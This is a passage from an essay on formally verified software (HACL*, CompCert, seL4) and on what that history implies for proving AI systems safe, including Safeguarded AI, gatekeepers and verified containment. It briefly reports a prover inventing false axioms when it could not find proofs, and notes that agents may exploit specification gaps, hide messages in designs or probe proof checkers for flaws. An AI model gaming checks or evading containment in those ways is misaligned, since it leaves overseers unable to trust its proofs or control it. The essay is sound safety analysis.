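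DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that the constant change in real programs "sounds the death knell for verification" because a proof about one version may be no help with the next. In Everest, the tools changed as well as the programs. The HACL* team stayed on an old version of F* in 2017 and 2018 because the language was changing too fast, and then needed nearly a year to catch up. The project also kept a 2019 version of Z3 until it began upgrading in 2024.

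A new solver version can break correct proofs. Z3 searches for proofs by rules of thumb, and even renaming a variable can change the search, so a proof that used to take a second may run out of time. Z3 has to prove more than 600,000 facts for Everest's code, so if one in 100,000 failed at random, each full build would have about six failures. The team reports fewer than that, but only after years of work to make the proofs robust. Studies of several finished projects found that 2% to 5% of proofs were unstable.

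A large body of proofs can also keep a project on old methods. By 2020 the F* developers had a better way of reasoning about memory, but HACL* and its sister projects had grown too large to convert, and HACL* still uses the older method.

Verification is still used in cryptography despite these problems, perhaps because the programs change so little. Mozilla's engineer didn't expect the imported code to need many updates. The researchers who maintain the proofs do most of the upkeep, since Firefox can keep using a version of HACL* that already works.

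### CompCert and seL4

CompCert and seL4, two other well-known verified systems, provide a rough comparison. CompCert is the C compiler that Appel used for his SHA-256 proof, and seL4 is an operating-system kernel that its developers verified in the proof assistant Isabelle.

| | HACL* | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2016 | Mid-2000s | Mid-2000s |
| Main results first published | 2017 | 2006 | 2009 |
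| Reported effort | About a person-week per simple primitive, several person-months for the three harder ones | About 2 person-years for the back-end | 11 or 12 person-years |
| Lines of proof per line of program | About 2 to 6 | About 5 to 6 | About 19 to 23 |
| Early milestone in use | Firefox, 2017 | Compiling flight-control software, by 2011 | Public release, 2014 |

The effort figure for CompCert comes from Xavier Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) and covers only the later stages of the compiler, from an intermediate language to assembly. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a 2011 paper on compiling flight-control software with CompCert, but this doesn't mean that an aircraft flew with the result. A public release doesn't imply serious use either, so the last row is only a loose guide. Even so, HACL* reached users much sooner after its start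 than the other two. One reason is that Mozilla could install a single primitive, whereas a compiler or kernel is of little use until most of it works.

The proof ratios are not strictly comparable, partly because they depend on what is counted. Donaldson counts 165,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or 200,000 with supporting libraries and automatically generated proofs. Isabelle users also write out many proof steps that F* passes to Z3.

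seL4 was expensive by any measure. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), about an operating system built on it, puts the cost at $350 per line, or roughly $3 million for the kernel. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports that the seL4 team expected a similar project to take 8 person-years the next time, about twice as long as one without proofs. Changes were costly too. According to Donaldson, adding one feature, a new kind of permission for replying to messages, took about a person-year of re-verification.

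### Why Firefox was a favourable case

Cryptographic primitives are unusually well suited to proof because they are small, rarely change, and have standards that define exactly what they should compute. Curve25519 was a favourable choice even among primitives because of the simplicity Bernstein pointed to.

Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a 1,000-line specification would need 100 times as much proof as a 100-line one, and splitting it into ten independent 100-line parts would reduce the total to a tenth. A cryptographic library is easy to split because the proof about a hash function doesn't depend on the proof about a key exchange. The parts of a kernel are much harder to separate because they share memory and call one another.

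Everest's progress depended heavily on what it was trying to verify. The team got X25519 into Firefox within two years, but using the same tools, it never finished its proof of the TLS handshake. The time to Firefox 57 therefore covers only the easiest part of the work.

People are also more likely to remember the projects that succeeded. Donaldson describes systems such as seL4 and CompCert as "islands of success" in a field with very limited practical impact, and recalls a colleague's advice that "if you want to have impact, change field". Langley's failed attempt is well documented only because Langley wrote about it. Most people who give up on a proof after a few weeks presumably publish nothing, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed.

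### What practitioners still find difficult

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who verify software and analysed 29 of the interviews. The table shows how many interviewees raised each point.

| Point raised | Interviewees, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Verification is most useful for critical software | 22 |
| It requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
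| Automatic tools are slow or perform poorly | 16 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| Requirements need to be well defined | 11 |
| Costs and benefits are a barrier to adoption | 10 |

The questions were open-ended, so these counts cover only people who raised a subject themselves, and others might have agreed if asked. One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". Another said the bottleneck was working out what a piece of code was supposed to do and expressing that in words or formulas.

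Brugger and colleagues group the answers into five main barriers: cost, the work of writing specifications and annotations, expertise, automation that is hard to control, and upkeep. The speed of the finished program, which had ruled out the verified curves of 2016, is not among them. Generated code still draws objections, however. One interviewee remembered engineers rejecting it because "No human would write this". Mozilla's reviewers had made similar complaints about early C code from HACL*.

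The sample probably makes verification look more practical than it is. The researchers recruited mainly through their own professional contacts, 21 of the 30 participants worked in academia or the public sector, and 17 helped develop tools they used. People who had tried verification once and given up were unlikely to be included. But the interviews took place before AI agents began writing large numbers of proofs in 2026. Eight interviewees already hoped that AI would help with proofs and specifications, and one thought it could "change the cost-benefit landscape".

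## What the record implies for proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to use machine-checked proofs to keep advanced AI systems under control. This is very different from verifying a key exchange, because the specification of X25519 fits into 73 lines of F*, while nobody has written a specification for safe behaviour. The history of verified cryptography is still relevant because it shows which parts of such work were slow and which now take much less effort.

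### What supporters propose

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people should deploy powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would run only such code. Secure hardware would also check that formal rules were met before a DNA synthesiser, drone or chip factory could act. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker, which can be tiny. The paper cites one with 300 lines of Python.

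They don't expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. A network would first learn a skill, and then the same network or another AI system would rewrite that skill as ordinary code, for which a proof is more realistic. The second route relies on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations.

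Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AI, and base that claim partly on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI system might find. But a proof may exist that no one has found, and the shortest one may be too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof is a reason for caution but not evidence of a flaw.

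*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

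The proofs about X25519 need no world model because they relate input bytes to output bytes. A rule that a robot must never injure anyone relates the robot's outputs to later events, so a proof has to include a description of how those events come about. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
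| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models people have written | Plain-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks representing some concepts |
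| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation |

Apart from its hardware assumptions, the X25519 proof would be at level 5 in the first column and level 3 in the second. A general-purpose assistant would need a much broader specification and a world model that covers people, and level 5 is out of reach for a model of people.

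### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

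Much of that plan has changed. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It focuses instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA was still accepting proposals for cybersecurity work in September, according to its *Funded projects*.

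In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple recalled estimating in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, when one critic expected 30 to 60. To Dalrymple, even five to ten years now seems too slow to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. The first tools for modelling physical systems are due at the end of 2027, and at the time of the interview that work was almost entirely theoretical.

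### Do the decades carry over?

One argument from the history of cryptography is that verified code took decades to reach browsers even though the algorithms had exact specifications. AI safety has no such specification, so proofs that an AI system is safe should take at least as long.

This record is a weak basis for forecasting how long it would take to prove an AI system safe. Getting verified cryptographic code into Firefox took anywhere from under two years to 35, depending on where the count starts. Much of the longer period went into inventing things that a new project can now use, such as separation logic, SMT solvers and proof assistants. The timeline of a single successful project is also little evidence of how long a different one would take.

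Project Everest's team verified X25519 quickly but never finished its proof of the TLS handshake. Proving a theorem about an AI system acting in the world would probably be much harder still, because the theorem would have to cover far more than a handshake. We can't tell from Everest how many years that would take.

### What cheaper proofs change

The opposite argument is that writing proofs was the bottleneck, and AI has removed it. Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and proving it correct. In 2023 they called the last two "the two really hard steps".

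AI has since become much better at both, so old estimates of proof labour are out of date. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In 2026, AI agents wrote most of the proofs for Microsoft's ML-KEM code and reproved a whole library in hours.

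The total time and cost need not fall as sharply. If proofs account for 80% of a project's cost and AI makes them 100 times cheaper, the project still costs 20.8% of the original amount. Making the proofs another 100 times cheaper saves less than 1% of the original cost. The remaining cost is for specifications, assumptions and adoption, which AI may also reduce, though probably not at the same rate.

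Mistakes in specifications also become more dangerous as proofs get easier to produce. An early version of CryptoProver invented false axioms when it couldn't find proofs, and an agent could similarly exploit a gap in a specification. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search expands. While appealing for applicants in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann wrote that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

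### Stating what "safe" means

The third argument is that proof was never the main obstacle for AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

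AI can help write specifications, as it already does for cryptography. Reviewers can compare an ML-KEM specification with an official standard and run it on published test cases. But there is no official definition of harm to compare a draft with, so people would have to decide what the right answers are before they could test the draft. Dalrymple and colleagues say that acceptable levels of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation, which faster theorem proving doesn't speed up.

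A critic who had worked on provable security in cryptography raised a related worry with Omohundro in 2024. Cryptographers, the critic said, had often proved a design secure and then discovered that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. The critic expected both mistakes to be more common in proofs about advanced AI.

Machine checking catches most errors in proofs, and would have exposed the missing step in the proof of OAEP, for example. But it doesn't ensure that the definitions are right. Goldwasser and Micali's definition was precise but left out attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted, and later definitions left out timing attacks. Cryptographers improved their definitions after people found new attacks, and developers could replace the affected software. If a gap in an AI system's safety specification led to a catastrophe, there might be no chance to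 fix the specification afterward.

Omohundro agreed that difficult philosophical questions remain, but wanted to start with infrastructure such as banking, communications and voting. AI-driven attacks on these systems will require automated defences, and Omohundro argued that attackers will get around any rules that nobody has proved robust. The critic welcomed this as more feasible, but noted that it omits many dangers, including biological weapons designed with AI.

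### Modelling the world

Proving that an AI system is safe would require a reliable model of what causes harm, as well as a definition of harm. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". Even with complete rules, Dickson adds, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world.

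Omohundro replied that physicists do know the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions, and that a proof doesn't have to predict every detail. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has constant energy E, and stretching the spring by a distance x takes energy kx²/2, where k is the stiffness. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it swings. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres.

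Omohundro's other example was bridges. Engineers have detailed design rules for bridges, and those that follow the rules rarely fall down. A proof assistant could check that an AI-designed bridge follows every rule.

This would be useful, but the proof's value would come from the rules, which engineers developed through long experience of building and testing. Nobody has comparable experience with highly capable AI. Omohundro also acknowledged that an attacker could make the rules' assumptions false, for example by tampering with the steel.

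The scope of the claim also matters. To prove that nobody can break into a program, a researcher has to describe the program and what an attacker can send it. Proving that the program can't harm anything else also requires describing everything else, including undiscovered faults in other people's software.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives 99.9%, but one in a thousand gives only 37%. The value of ε is hard to justify, especially when the AI system may create situations that nobody has seen before.

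They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, which implies that accurate world models are possible. But a system planning harm needs to predict only one course of events well, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course that the system's actions might produce. Their stronger point is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world. In a formal model, these assumptions are at least explicit, so others can challenge them.

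A 2024 bet is a small test of the proposals. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher who doubted them, bet that nobody would make a mechanical lock and prove it unpickable by the end of 2026. The supporter who took the other side later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started within six months. That estimate is better evidence of how little work was under way than of whether such a lock is possible.

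### Proofs about small neural networks

Jason Gross, one of Fiat-Crypto's developers, has tried to prove properties of neural networks directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. They then used 102 proof strategies to prove minimum levels of accuracy for them.

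In the main experiment, each list had four numbers, and each number had 64 possible values. Running a network on all 64^4 lists, about 17 million, proves its accuracy. This soon becomes impossible for longer lists, since lists of 20 numbers would require more than 10^36 runs. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works.

These networks give every number in the list a positive weight, which depends partly on the last number. Each number then adds its weight times a "vote" for or against each possible answer. In a simplified example, take one possible largest number, one possible last number, and one wrong answer that competes with the right one:

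- The largest number has weight 8 and votes 3 in favour of the right answer, which contributes 24.
- The most damaging smaller number has weight 1 and votes 5 against it, which contributes −5.
- Three such numbers contribute −15, so the total is at least 24 − 15 = 9.

The total is positive even in the worst case, so the right answer beats this competitor for every choice of the other numbers. The network also divides by the sum of the weights, but that can't change the sign. The proof only has to consider lists with up to three different values: the largest number, the last number and the most damaging other number. That leaves roughly 64^3, or 262,144, combinations. If the total for a worst case is negative, the proof counts every list which that case covers as a possible error, although the network may get many of them right. The proved accuracy is therefore often lower than the true accuracy.

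Even shorter proofs replace the network's tables of numbers with simple patterns, such as "larger numbers get more weight". The patterns never fit exactly, and the differences look like random noise. If 100 of these differences are each randomly 1 or −1, their sum is usually around 10 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each difference has to allow for a sum of 100. Such overestimates compound from one stage of the network to the next, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

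Fiat-Crypto's developers got around a similar problem in their range analysis by supplying an equivalent formula that was easier to bound, but unstructured noise has no such formula.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, regards the experiment as close to a negative result. The resources needed for the proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much, and today's models are far larger. The task also had an exact specification, which safety lacks.

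The noise is also an obstacle to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract a network's knowledge and rewrite it as verified code. The new code would have to either reproduce the noise or behave slightly differently from the network. AI systems may eventually extract the knowledge and write the code better than people can.

### Verifying the software around an AI system

Dougherty distinguishes two ways a system can fail: the program may not meet its specification, or the specification may not match the world. A proof about the program can rule out only the first. Dougherty therefore doesn't try to prove that an AI system is correct, and treats verified software as one layer of protection among several.

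Dalrymple's programme never aimed to prove that an AI system was safe either. In the interview, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in a suitable container. The AI system would work inside verified software, and any product it released, such as a program or a small neural network for a single task, would come with a proof.

A design could be proved to meet every requirement and still contain something unwanted, such as a hidden message in the surface pattern of a face mask. Dalrymple would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as choosing the smoothest shape, until only one answer was possible. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce about 5–12% of GDP. That is a lot of work, but anyone who accepted a restriction to those tasks would be at a disadvantage against less cautious competitors.

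ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call is closer to what has already worked in cryptography. It covers attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer, and excludes tricking employees, wrong settings, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA puts the covered attacks at 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. The suggested targets include:

- TLS, certificate checks and software updates
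- servers for SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely
- the software that runs AI models, which must protect the models themselves and keep different customers' data apart
- proof checkers, which AI agents will test relentlessly for mistakes

Another suggestion is to verify the software that manages a WireGuard network. A company might use such software to decide which laptops can reach which servers. The proof would have to show that only authorised devices receive the necessary keys and addresses, and that a device loses access when an administrator removes it. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works, which existing proofs about the protocol and its primitives would help justify.

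ARIA doesn't intend to rely on the proofs alone. Each team has six weeks to build and verify a component, and an independent group then spends a week trying to break it. ARIA warns in the call that specifications may be incomplete, that attackers may use methods nobody has modelled, and that assumptions may fail in real use. The bugs in Bertie and libcrux support all three warnings.

This narrower aim could realistically succeed because many of the targets have written standards and developers can replace one component at a time. Success would make it harder for an AI system to break out of its container or for a thief to steal a model, but it would not stop an AI system from misusing access that people had deliberately given it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

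### How the time available changes the case

The value of each approach depends on how soon AI becomes much more capable. Suppose AI systems that can outperform human experts at almost everything arrive before ARIA's programme ends in late 2027.

Proofs might by then cost almost nothing, but society would have only about a year to agree on acceptable risks and check the world models. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists checking the models. Verified software with an existing standard is much more feasible on this schedule. Agents can already verify new cryptographic code quickly, although adoption could still take longer than the proofs, as it did in Linux.

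If such systems took until 2040 to arrive, researchers could test safety specifications on limited systems, find where they fail and revise them, as cryptographers did with their definitions of security. The extra time would not guarantee success. A deliberate slowdown would have a similar benefit. It would help most with specifications and world models, where people still have to do much of the work, and least with the proofs that AI can already write.
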